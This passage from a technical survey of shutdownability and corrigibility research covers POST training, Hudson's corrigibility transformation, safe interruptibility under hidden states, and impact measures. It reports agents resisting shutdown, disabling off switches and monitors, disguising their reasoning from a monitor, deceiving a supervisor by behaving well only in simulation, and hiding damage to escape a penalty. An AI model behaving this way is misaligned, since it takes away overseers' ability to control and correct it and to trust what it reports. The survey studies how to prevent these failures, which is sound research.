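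An agent plays the same grid 32 times. Its reward in run i is the share it collects of the coins available for the length it chose, multiplied by

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where a is how often it has already chosen that length and k is the number of lengths available. An agent that collects everything earns an average of 0.50 per run if it always chooses the same one of two lengths, and 1.02 if it chooses at random.

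The method works only if the agent can't remember its earlier choices. An agent that remembered them could alternate between the two lengths and earn 1.03 without choosing at random, so this is another guarantee that a better informed agent could break.

Cullen and colleagues measured randomness on a scale where 1 means two lengths are equally likely. Their agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 under two training algorithms. The agents also collected 11% and 18% larger shares of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did.

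The newest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training used 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad short trajectory and a good and a bad long one. On 500 prompts about new kinds of tasks, Qwen's probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's fell from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost always avoided the bad options.

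A second test gave the models a choice that their training had not covered. They could make later shutdown more likely, which raised their expected score but lowered their score at every length. A fully neutral agent would never do this.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown is the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

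The training clearly carried over to the new choice, but the remaining probabilities are far from zero. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so was better at every length, so it may have learned a general aversion instead of Neutrality. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model had the option to influence a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. The prompts describe the choices explicitly, so these tests don't show how a model would respond to an unclear command.

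The researchers hope POST will be easier to train than full alignment, partly because trainers can readily see how long a trajectory lasts. They have not yet tested this.

Thorstad objects to the loss of performance. A POST agent chooses at random between a short and a long trajectory, no matter how much more valuable the coin on the long one is. The measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss because it compares the agent only with the best result for its chosen length. Thornley answers that agents in the wider world will rarely face such a choice, and that Neutrality+ lets them make long-term investments. That reduces the loss but, as the theft example shows, doesn't eliminate it.

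### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method changes almost any goal into one under which the agent accepts updates, including shutdown. It first gives the agent an effective way to refuse updates without penalty. The agent can then take each action a as a₀, refusing any update that arrives during the action, or as a₁, accepting it. Because refusing carries no penalty, the agent has no reason to give anything up for another way to prevent updates.

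The transformation then changes the reward. Let Q(s, a₀) be the expected total reward under the agent's original goal if it takes the refusing version of action a in state s. The agent receives Q(s, a₀) immediately whichever version it chooses, plus a small bonus δ if it chooses to accept updates. It maximizes only this immediate reward, so it loses nothing if an update later changes its goal.

The table applies this to the parcel robot, with a bonus of 1:

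| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Set out, refuse updates | **100** | 100 |
| Set out, accept updates | 70 | **101** |
| Disable the switch first, refuse updates | 95 | 95 |
| Disable the switch first, accept updates | 95 | 96 |

Hudson proves that this goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent's best actions are the same as they would be if its goal were certain to survive every update sent through a designated channel. Until the first request, the agent also performs as well as it would under the original goal. The theorem assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival. The performance claim also requires that an action's effects don't depend on which goal the agent has.

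The proof relies on refusal always working, because otherwise the possibility of an update would affect the value of a₀. Suppose the robot thinks that refusal fails one time in five. With a 30% chance of a shutdown request, setting out and refusing is worth 94, while disabling the switch first is still worth 95. The bonus raises these to 95 and 96, so the robot disables the switch. It does this whenever it thinks refusal fails more than one time in six.

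Hudson also notes that the method doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when doing so loses no utility, and advises designers to ensure that tampering with update channels at least slightly reduces the agent's utility. If an action prevents requests and also saves time, as writing reassuring reports might, the agent has a reason to take it under the transformed goal.

### What happens to an unclear update

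The theorem extends to partially observed environments if the agent can fully observe its own goal. The proof treats the agent's beliefs about everything else as part of the state. The agent can therefore be badly informed about the world and still prefer to accept updates.

The robot doesn't have to recognise a command, because it decides to accept updates before any arrive. If the channel loses a message, no update happens, and if it passes on a forged one, the forged update takes effect. The robot also has no reason to repair the channel, since a repair that takes as long as one delivery lowers the robot's reward from 101 to 100.

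The guarantee covers only designated channels. If the shutdown button fails and an operator tries to unplug the agent instead, the agent may still have a reason to stop her. Hudson's first experiment deliberately includes both kinds of channel. An agent had to cross two tiles that could shut it down, only one of them designated. It was supposed to accept shutdown from the designated tile and disable the other.

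The designated tile sent a signal 90% of the time. When both tiles were active, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, and no other method exceeded 10%. When only the designated tile was active, agents disabled it in 80% of runs if they couldn't refuse a signal, which supports offering free refusal.

Hudson then tested three language models on coding problems they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

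The first drop is weak evidence for the method, because the new prompt told the models not to disable the monitor. The drop in disguised reasoning is more informative. The prompt also told the models to think and write as though they would disable the monitor, which removed the reason to hide their plans. But the prompt didn't train the models to have the transformed goal.

### Requests based on partial information

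Hudson notes that a shutdown request may be mistaken if the human has only partial information. The transformed agent accepts the request anyway, because its reward for accepting doesn't depend on whether the human is right. The agent therefore doesn't override a human it thinks is mistaken, but it also accepts harmful updates from a misinformed human.

Hudson relies on the original goal to motivate the agent to keep the human informed and to ensure that shutdown does no harm. If that goal rewards frank reports, the transformed goal does too. But if the designer forgot to include such a reward, or training failed to instil it, the transformed goal will also lack it, and the human may never learn that the goal needs an update.

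## Safe interruptibility and hidden states

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to resist interruption if it finds that it earns less reward in places where people tend to stop it, even if its designers gave it a sensible goal. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not change the policy it finally learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines this property formally and proves that some common learning algorithms have it.

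"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a human then shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, less than sorting earns, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers cared more about the boxes outside.

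### The interruption scheme

Utility indifference deals with this kind of problem by compensating the agent. Orseau and Armstrong leave the rewards alone and override the agent's behaviour, so that from its own point of view it seems to have chosen to stop. Their scheme has three parts:

- The *interruption policy* is what the agent does when interrupted, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff.
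- The *trigger function* I(h) gives a number between 0 and 1 for each history h of the agent's actions and observations.
- The sequence θₜ limits the probability of interruption at time t and rises towards 1.

At each step the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θₜ · I(h), and otherwise follows its own *base policy*.

The limit is there because an agent that always had to stop at the same place would never learn what lies beyond it. θₜ is the probability that the agent responds once someone has pressed the button, not how often people press it, so the agent deliberately ignores some presses while it learns. One schedule that the proofs allow has the agent ignore 10% of presses in a state after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience would not permit this.

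A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every trigger function and interruption policy, there is a sequence θₜ rising to 1 under which the base policy's value approaches that of the best policy without interruptions. A weaker version requires only that the gap between these values, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. Under either version, the agent eventually acts as if it will never be interrupted again.

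### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate Q(s, a), the discounted total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and arrives in s′. With a discount factor γ, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

while Sarsa moves it towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. If a human interrupts in s′, then a′ comes from the interruption policy, and Sarsa marks down whatever led there. Q-learning uses the best action in s′ whether or not the agent got to take it.

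Suppose an agent can stay in one room for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to another for a reward of 1 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions in the second room send the agent back with no reward at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first room, while Q-learning still learns to move. Sarsa also learns to move with a small change, which is to draw the next action a′ in its update from its own base policy instead of using the action that the interruption imposed.

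The theorems for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume a finite MDP in which the agent can reach any state from any other and keeps trying every action in every state. Under these conditions, Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal values no matter which policy produced the data. The base policy explores less and less, so it converges to the best policy for those values.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the Q-learning result to overrides that depend on the agent's whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects the policy before letting the agent act. The agent has to record the action that was carried out, which may not be the one it chose. The overrides must still depend only on the policy and a state that the agent observes.

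### What the trigger may depend on

The trigger is by definition a function of the agent's own history. The MDP theorems further restrict it to a function of the current state, but Orseau and Armstrong note that most of the results don't need this restriction. A trigger that depends on the past changes the agent's policy but not the environment.

The definition doesn't cover a human who acts on something the agent can't see, unless the agent observes her pressing the button. The press is then part of the history, so the trigger can depend on it whatever her reasons were. The Q-learning theorem still doesn't apply, because it also requires the agent's observation to be the full state. Observing a button that she presses in most dangerous situations gives the agent only part of the information she had.

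Orseau and Armstrong's most general theorem covers agents that don't see the state. It concerns an ideal agent, based on earlier work by Lattimore and Hutter, that goes through a list of all possible environments. The agent follows the best policy for the first environment on the list that fits everything it has observed, and it occasionally explores at random. With θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), the agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense in every deterministic computable environment.

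Hidden facts cause no problem here, for two reasons. First, in a deterministic environment, the agent's past actions determine everything that happens, including what only the human sees, so her private information is formally a function of the agent's history. Second, the agent rules out a candidate environment after a single contradictory observation, whatever the reason for the action that produced it. Q-learning instead averages outcomes, so its estimates depend on which cases are recorded. However, the theorem doesn't cover environments with real randomness, and no computer could run the agent. The agent would also still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps.

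### An agent that learns from a censored record

The reasons behind an action can affect what Q-learning learns if the agent can't see the state. In a one-step example, two hidden states are equally common and look identical to the agent. "Go" is worth +4 in the good state and −6 in the bad one, and "stop" is worth 0 in both. Without interruptions, "go" averages −1, so the agent should learn to stop.

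Now add a human who sees the state and turns "go" into "stop" in 80% of bad cases. When the agent chooses "go", the state is good half the time, bad with no interruption 10% of the time, and bad with an interruption 40% of the time. The outcomes recorded for "go" average

(0.5 · 4 − 0.1 · 6) / 0.6 ≈ +2.3.

The agent therefore learns to go. Going earns 1.4 per episode while the human is watching, because she catches most of the bad cases, but loses 1 per episode after she leaves.

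Changing how the agent records interrupted episodes doesn't help:

| How the agent records an interruption | Learned value of "go" | Agent learns to |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | −1 | stop |
| As "stop", the action carried out | +2.3 | go |
| As "go", the action it chose | +1.4 | go |
| Not at all | +2.3 | go |

If the agent could see the state, it would learn from the uninterrupted bad cases that "go" is worth −6 there. Interruptions would only make those cases rarer and the learning slower.

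The human's extra information causes the error. If she saw no more than the agent and interrupted 80% of all attempts to go, the recorded outcomes would still average −1. If she sees the state and interrupts a fraction q of bad cases, they average (3q − 1)/(1 − q/2), which is positive once q exceeds one third and approaches 4 as q approaches 1. The more bad cases she interrupts, the more strongly the agent learns to go. The rising θₜ has the same effect. When the agent ignores most presses, its record is nearly accurate, but once it responds to more than about 42% of them, new outcomes of "go" average above zero.

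This agent meets half of the definition, since it doesn't resist or try to avoid interruption, but it fails the other half because interruptions have changed what it does when nobody interrupts.

### Earlier results on hidden states

The underlying result is over 30 years old. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), worked out what Q-learning converges to when the agent treats each observation X as if it were a state. For one-step episodes, their formula reduces to

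Q(X, a) = Σₛ P(s | X, a) · R(s, a),

where P(s | X, a) is the long-run probability of state s when the agent observes X and takes action a, under the policy it followed while learning. In the example, the probability of the bad state given "go" is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, when it should be one half. That gives 5/6 · 4 − 1/6 · 6, which is again about +2.3.

In an MDP, the policy followed during learning does not affect the final values, as long as it tries every action in every state often enough. Q-learning is safely interruptible because of this advantage, but Singh and colleagues write that "No algorithm for POMDPs can retain that advantage". They also show that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

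*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) studies an agent that acts on a memory z instead of the state. The proof replaces P(s | z, a) with P(s | z), which assumes that, given z, the action carries no further information about the state. This holds if whoever picks the action sees only z, but fails if a human who sees the state overrides the agent.

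In a task with several steps, a human can distort what an agent learns even if she knows no more than it does. Suppose a robot without memory reaches the same junction by two routes, equally often, and "go" at the junction is worth +4 after the first route and −6 after the second. "Go" then averages −1. If a human sends the robot back to the first route 80% of the times it picks the second, 90% of arrivals come by the first route, and "go" averages +3. Her interruptions depend only on what the robot saw at the time, but they change how often it has come by each route, which is hidden from it at the junction.

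Statisticians call the one-step version of the problem *confounding*, meaning that a hidden variable affects both the action and its outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) traces it to the difference between a past decision-maker who used the hidden variable and a new policy that can't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the usual correction for another party's choices, weighting each outcome by how likely the action was, uses the wrong weights if they leave out the hidden variable.

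*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) demonstrates the effect in the video game Pong. An expert program hits the ball towards the centre mainly when its opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner trained on the expert's games with the opponent hidden from view overestimates the value of central shots. Standard deep Q-learning failed to find an effective policy from these games and performed worse than it did without the expert's data.

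### Several agents

When several agents learn at once, each agent's choice can be a hidden variable for the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake when there is snow on the road.

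El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. Their definition requires that agents keep exploring all states and actions, and that interruptions don't affect how an agent updates its values after a given state and action. They assume every agent sees the state. If each agent also sees the others' actions, Q-learning meets the new definition.

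If each agent sees only its own action, Q-learning is not safely interruptible, even in a game with a single state. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 point if they match. The second agent currently prefers 1 but picks an action at random 20% of the time, so playing 0 earns the first agent a point 10% of the time. If interruptions then force the second agent to play 1 in 90% of rounds, playing 0 earns a point only 1% of the time. The first agent can't tell that interruptions caused the drop, so it lowers its estimate of the value of playing 0.

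The proposed repair is to delete every step in which any agent was interrupted. It requires two assumptions about observation. First, each agent receives a signal after every step indicating whether a human interrupted any of them. Second, given the state and all the agents' actions, the interruption is independent of the outcome. El Mhamdi and colleagues derive this independence from their model, in which the state is visible and interruptions affect only the choice of action.

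Deleting interrupted episodes can mislead an agent even when no state is hidden. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a short example in which, ignoring discounting, one action is worth 1/3 and another 1/2. The worse action sometimes leads to a state where a human always interrupts. Deleting those episodes raises that action's apparent value to 2/3, so the agent chooses it and is interrupted more often. Here the interruption comes after the outcome and depends on it. In the example with two hidden states, the interruption comes before the outcome but still depends on what the outcome would have been, and deletion leaves the value of "go" at +2.3.

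### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of safe interruptibility. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The shorter path goes through a square that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. A longer path passes a button that disables the interruption.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were recent at the time. A2C, which learns about the policy it is following, learned to press the button. As the theory predicted, Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. But they first had to change Rainbow's code so that it recorded the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed.

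Langlois and Everitt repeated the test in 2021 with four algorithms. Q-learning and a version of the modified Sarsa left the button alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary algorithm disabled the interruption. The safe algorithms differ from the others in whether their values take future overrides into account. Whether an algorithm learns about its own policy can't explain the difference, because the modified Sarsa does so too.

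An algorithm that ignores overrides can also ignore harmful changes to its own actions. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky because they ignored this effect.

In a third test, the supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it do a real task, and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both settings, and the supervisor caught it every time. The evolutionary algorithm learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, although it earned less reward, because its behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

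None of these experiments tested interruptions based on hidden information. The off-switch grid is described as a warehouse where the agent must sometimes stop to avoid hitting workers, but the grid contains no workers, and a coin toss determines when the agent is interrupted. If a human stopped the agent whenever a worker was in the corridor, and the agent couldn't see workers, it would learn that the corridor was nearly always clear.

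### Memory and beliefs

The robot at the junction only has to remember which route it took. That memory lets it distinguish the two hidden states, so redirecting it no longer affects what it learns about "go". *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) shows that Q-learning on a window of recent observations comes close to the best policy if older observations soon stop mattering. The result covers an agent that explores using its own memory, so it doesn't cover interruptions by a human who sees more than the agent does. The agent in the one-step example has nothing to remember, but remembering an interruption would help if the hidden state lasted for several episodes.

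An agent with a correct model of its world can use beliefs instead. Because the bad state occurs half the time, it calculates that "go" averages −1 and stops, whatever the human has done. But as Sinha and colleagues point out, beliefs depend on a model that a learning agent doesn't have. If the learning agent estimates the model from the outcomes of "go", it will conclude that the bad state occurs one time in six.

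Other methods try to limit the damage using the record alone. Li and colleagues have the agent assume the worst about cases in which it didn't get to take an action. If the agent always chose "go", this gives "go" a value of 0.6 · 2.33 − 0.4 · 6 = −1, which happens to be correct. But it gives "stop" a value of −3.6, because the agent assumes that stopping could have gone badly in the other 60% of cases. The agent therefore still goes unless it already knows that "stop" is worth 0. Across twelve Atari games with hidden variables, their algorithm consistently did better than standard deep Q-learning.

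*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) both correct the estimates using *proxies*, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. The sound of footsteps, for example, might be a proxy for the workers in the corridor. The corrections work only if the proxies are informative enough, and the record isn't always sufficient to check this.

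### Telling the agent about the interruption

Suppose the agent learns that a human overrode 40% of its attempts to go, but not why, and knows that the other 60% contributed 1.4 to the average. "Go" is then worth more than "stop" only if the missing cases would have averaged better than −3.5, and the agent can't tell whether they would have from the interruptions alone. If the human adds that the state was bad in those cases, and identifies the bad cases she let through, the agent can fill in −6 for each missing case and get the correct average of −1.

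The agent can also find this out without an explanation if it sees the button. Suppose it responds to nine presses in ten, as θₜ allows. The tenth is a small experiment on what happens when nobody stops it. If the agent counts each of those outcomes ten times, the average is

0.5 · 4 − 0.1 · 6 − 0.4 · 6 = −1.

This works because the agent knows how likely it was to ignore each press. But every such experiment loses 6, and these experiments become rarer as θₜ rises, so the estimate becomes less reliable for the same amount of data.

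Adding the button to the agent's observations without this weighting gives a different result. The agent learns that "go" is worth −6 after a press and +2.3 otherwise, and both values are correct while the human is there. If she leaves without the agent noticing, it treats the unpressed button as a sign of safety and loses 1 per episode. If it can tell that she has left, it learns to stop, and it would then give up as much as 1.4 per episode to have her back. An agent that seeks supervision isn't safely interruptible, because the definition requires it to act as if interruptions will never come. Many designers might prefer such an agent anyway.

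*Enter the Matrix* (2017) takes the opposite approach and hides interruptions from the agent. When someone presses the button, the agent's internal picture of the world stops tracking reality and continues as if nothing had happened. In the two-state example, this would restore the correct average if the simulation gave −6 for every interrupted attempt. To program that, the designer would have to know what the human saw and how badly the attempt would have gone.

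Explaining interruptions to an agent also carries a risk, because an agent that knows when and why people interrupt it knows what to avoid or conceal. Whether it uses that knowledge depends on what it is learning to maximise. An agent that uses the human's reasons to estimate what "go" would be worth if she did not intervene has no incentive to evade her. The evolutionary algorithm in Langlois and Everitt's test maximised the reward it received, including when it was overridden, and it learned to deceive the supervisor even though no one had explained the interruptions to it.

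## Impact measures when effects are out of sight

An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone thinks of interrupting it. An *impact measure* penalizes an agent for how much its actions change the world or what can still be achieved in it. The penalty is meant to limit the damage when the designer has given the agent a wrong or incomplete goal and hasn't noticed yet. Carey and Everitt suggest using such penalties to make an agent cautious, so that shutting it down does no harm on average.

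Designers can usually say what a task requires, but they can't list everything the agent should leave alone. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room gains nothing by sparing a vase in its path. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes goal-setting as a repeated game in which designers set a goal, watch the agent pursue it and then correct the goal. If the agent breaks expensive machinery in the first round, the correction comes too late. The paper's penalty therefore discourages changes that would interfere with many goals, in the hope that the correct goal, which nobody has written down, stays achievable.

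Most proposals share one form. After action a in state s leads to a new state s₁, the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s₁; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far s₁ departs from a *baseline* state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible steps. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette but walk around a vase to save it.

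### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure damage by what the agent can no longer reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over the agent's policies. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across the whole set of states S:

d(s₁; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s₁; y), 0).

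Suppose a room contains many vases, γ is 1, and the agent can go anywhere and undo anything except breaking a vase. Breaking one vase puts the half of all states in which it is intact out of reach, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking two raises the penalty to 3/4, and breaking a hundred raises it almost to 1. A simpler penalty, which depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, is 1 in all three cases, so it gives the agent no reason to spare the other vases once it has broken one.

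The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before it reached a hungry customer, because the customer eating it would have been irreversible.

If the baseline is instead the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own good work, which is called *offsetting*. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end and broke. Some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

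*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, so it penalizes the agent only once for each change and gives it no reason to reverse the change later. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step, so the baseline includes its breaking. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a model to predict what would happen with and without the agent's last action if the agent did nothing from then on.

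### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that the agent could earn by taking action a now and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

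The baseline is again stepwise inaction. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. In Turner and colleagues' experiments on small grids, five randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects that none of the goals described. They attribute this to correlation between goals, since an action that ruins the prospects for one goal often ruins them for others.

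Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas AUP also penalises gains, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If the agent would be switched off if it did nothing, hiding in the factory keeps it running and raises its ability to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. In the 2018 tests with the never-acted baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalised for changes in either direction did not.

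The penalty on gains works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose the agent can disable its switch at either of two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step. Disabling the switch at the first step gains almost nothing over waiting, because the agent could still disable it at the second. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. The model-free version of AUP failed their off-switch test for this reason.

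### The future-task reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar measure from the idea that someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent earns an extra reward for being able to reach a goal state that someone might choose later, with every state equally likely to be chosen. In its simplest form the extra reward is

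β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)],

where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from s to goal i, F(i) is the probability of that goal, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. An agent with this reward would take the sushi, since some future tasks might involve it.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues simulate a second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. If it is now in state s′, the last factor becomes

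E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))],

so the slower of the two agents determines the credit. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, the second agent can never reach a goal that needs it, and saving it earns the first agent nothing. When the environment involves no chance, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that the agent then has no reason to interfere.

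They run the default policy from the start because stepwise inaction can miss damage that the agent could still prevent. For example, an agent on its way to a shop opens the front door, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and the agent gains nothing by closing it. Running the default policy from the start gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also brings back offsetting.

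Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, to counter offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

### What the measures take as given

| Measure | What it compares | Usual baseline | What it is computed from |
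|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | How easily the agent can reach each state | Doing nothing for the last step | The true state and a model of inaction |
| AUP | How well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal | Doing nothing for this step | The true state and learned values for each goal |
| Future-task reward | How soon the agent could reach each possible goal state | A default policy followed from the start | The true state and a simulated default state |

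All three measures are defined in an MDP, so the agent sees the state. It still can't compute a penalty from observation alone, because the baseline is a state that never occurred and so can't be measured by any sensor. In the 2018 experiments, the results of doing nothing came from a perfect model of the environment.

The comparison is also of little use unless doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noted in 2018 that an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because in the baseline the car has crashed.

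In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes the exact weather, so a penalty for changing any detail of the state makes the agent do nothing. Lindner and colleagues discuss avoiding this by describing the state more coarsely. But the agent can then destroy, without penalty, whatever the description leaves out, just as if the agent couldn't see it.

### A vase that the robot can't see

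Suppose a robot can take a short way through an unlit corner, which is worth 3 more than the long way. Half the time, the short way leads the robot to break a vase that its sensors don't detect. Losing the vase is worth −10 to its owner, and the penalty is on the same scale. On average, the short way is worth 2 less than the long way (3 − 5 = −2), so the robot should go the long way.

| Penalty computed from | Charge if the vase breaks | Charge if it survives | Average charge | Robot's choice |
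|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true state | 10 | 0 | 5 | Long way |
| The robot's observations | 0 | 0 | 0 | Short way |
| Expectations, with the vase in the robot's model | 5 | 5 | 5 | Long way |
| Expectations, without the vase in the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | Short way |

The penalty on the true state works even though the robot can't see the vase, because a robot that learns by trial and error finds that the corner lowers its score by 5 on average and avoids it. But whoever applies the penalty has to see the vase. This is possible in a simulator, where the designer has access to the full state, but much harder in someone's house.

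The penalty on expectations can apply even if no one sees the vase, but only if the robot considers that there might be one. If the robot assigns probability q to a vase being in the corner, it expects a penalty of 5q and takes the short way unless q is above 0.6. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, consider gaps in a robot's model inevitable, because any practical model of a complex setting ignores parts of it.

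AUP already uses an expectation, because Qᵢ(s, a) averages over everything the action might lead to. The penalty can therefore miss a risk even when the agent sees the whole state. If an action is equally likely to raise or lower the value of an auxiliary goal by 10, the average change is zero, so AUP gives no penalty. A penalty on actual losses would average 5.

### Why concealment can pay

In the unseen vase case, the robot doesn't know what it has broken. A different problem arises when the robot has information that the penalty doesn't take into account. Suppose the owner installs a light and a camera in the corner, and the penalty compares a photograph taken at the end of the job with one of an undisturbed room. The robot can now see the vase but still knocks it over half the time. If it does, it can sweep up the pieces and replace the vase with a cheap copy, which takes effort worth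 1.

| What the robot does | Robot's average score | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the long way | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the short way and leaves any pieces | −2 | −2 |
| Takes the short way and hides any breakage | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The robot takes the short way and hides the damage. Without the penalty, it would also take the short way, but it would leave the pieces where the owner could find them, and the owner could then correct its goal. The penalty therefore prevents no breakages and leads the robot to hide the evidence that something is wrong. The penalty has its intended effect only if hiding a breakage takes effort worth more than 6, since the robot has to hide one on half its trips and gains only 3 per trip by taking the short way.

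This is offsetting with the state described differently. Lindner and colleagues say that an agent that offsets "covers up its tracks". If the penalty depends on the true state, the agent has to undo an effect to avoid it, which is sometimes what the designer wants, as with the open door. But if the penalty depends on a photograph, the agent only has to make the room look right, which usually takes less effort than repairing a vase.

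Under stepwise inaction, the robot can't escape the penalty afterwards. If the camera takes a picture after every action, the robot is penalised for the breakage as soon as it happens, and sweeping up later doesn't remove the penalty. The robot can still switch off the light first, though. A penalty on any change in the picture would be large for that, but one based on what the agent can still achieve would be very small, because the agent can easily switch the light back on. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that AUP penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. This is normally an advantage, since it lets an agent move a crate and put it back, but here it means the robot is barely penalised for switching off the light.

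A penalty on the robot's expectations is harder to escape this way, because replacing the vase with a copy doesn't change what the robot believes it broke. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a belief-based version of AUP. However, the designer has to be able to compute the penalty from the robot's actual beliefs, not from its reports about them.

### Tests in larger environments

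The early tests used grids with a few dozen states. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells. Its reward ignored the green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the final pattern of green cells differed from the one that would have formed without the agent.

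With so many states, the agent couldn't learn values for random goals defined state by state. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of the game. A neural network learned to compress each image to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, and another 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

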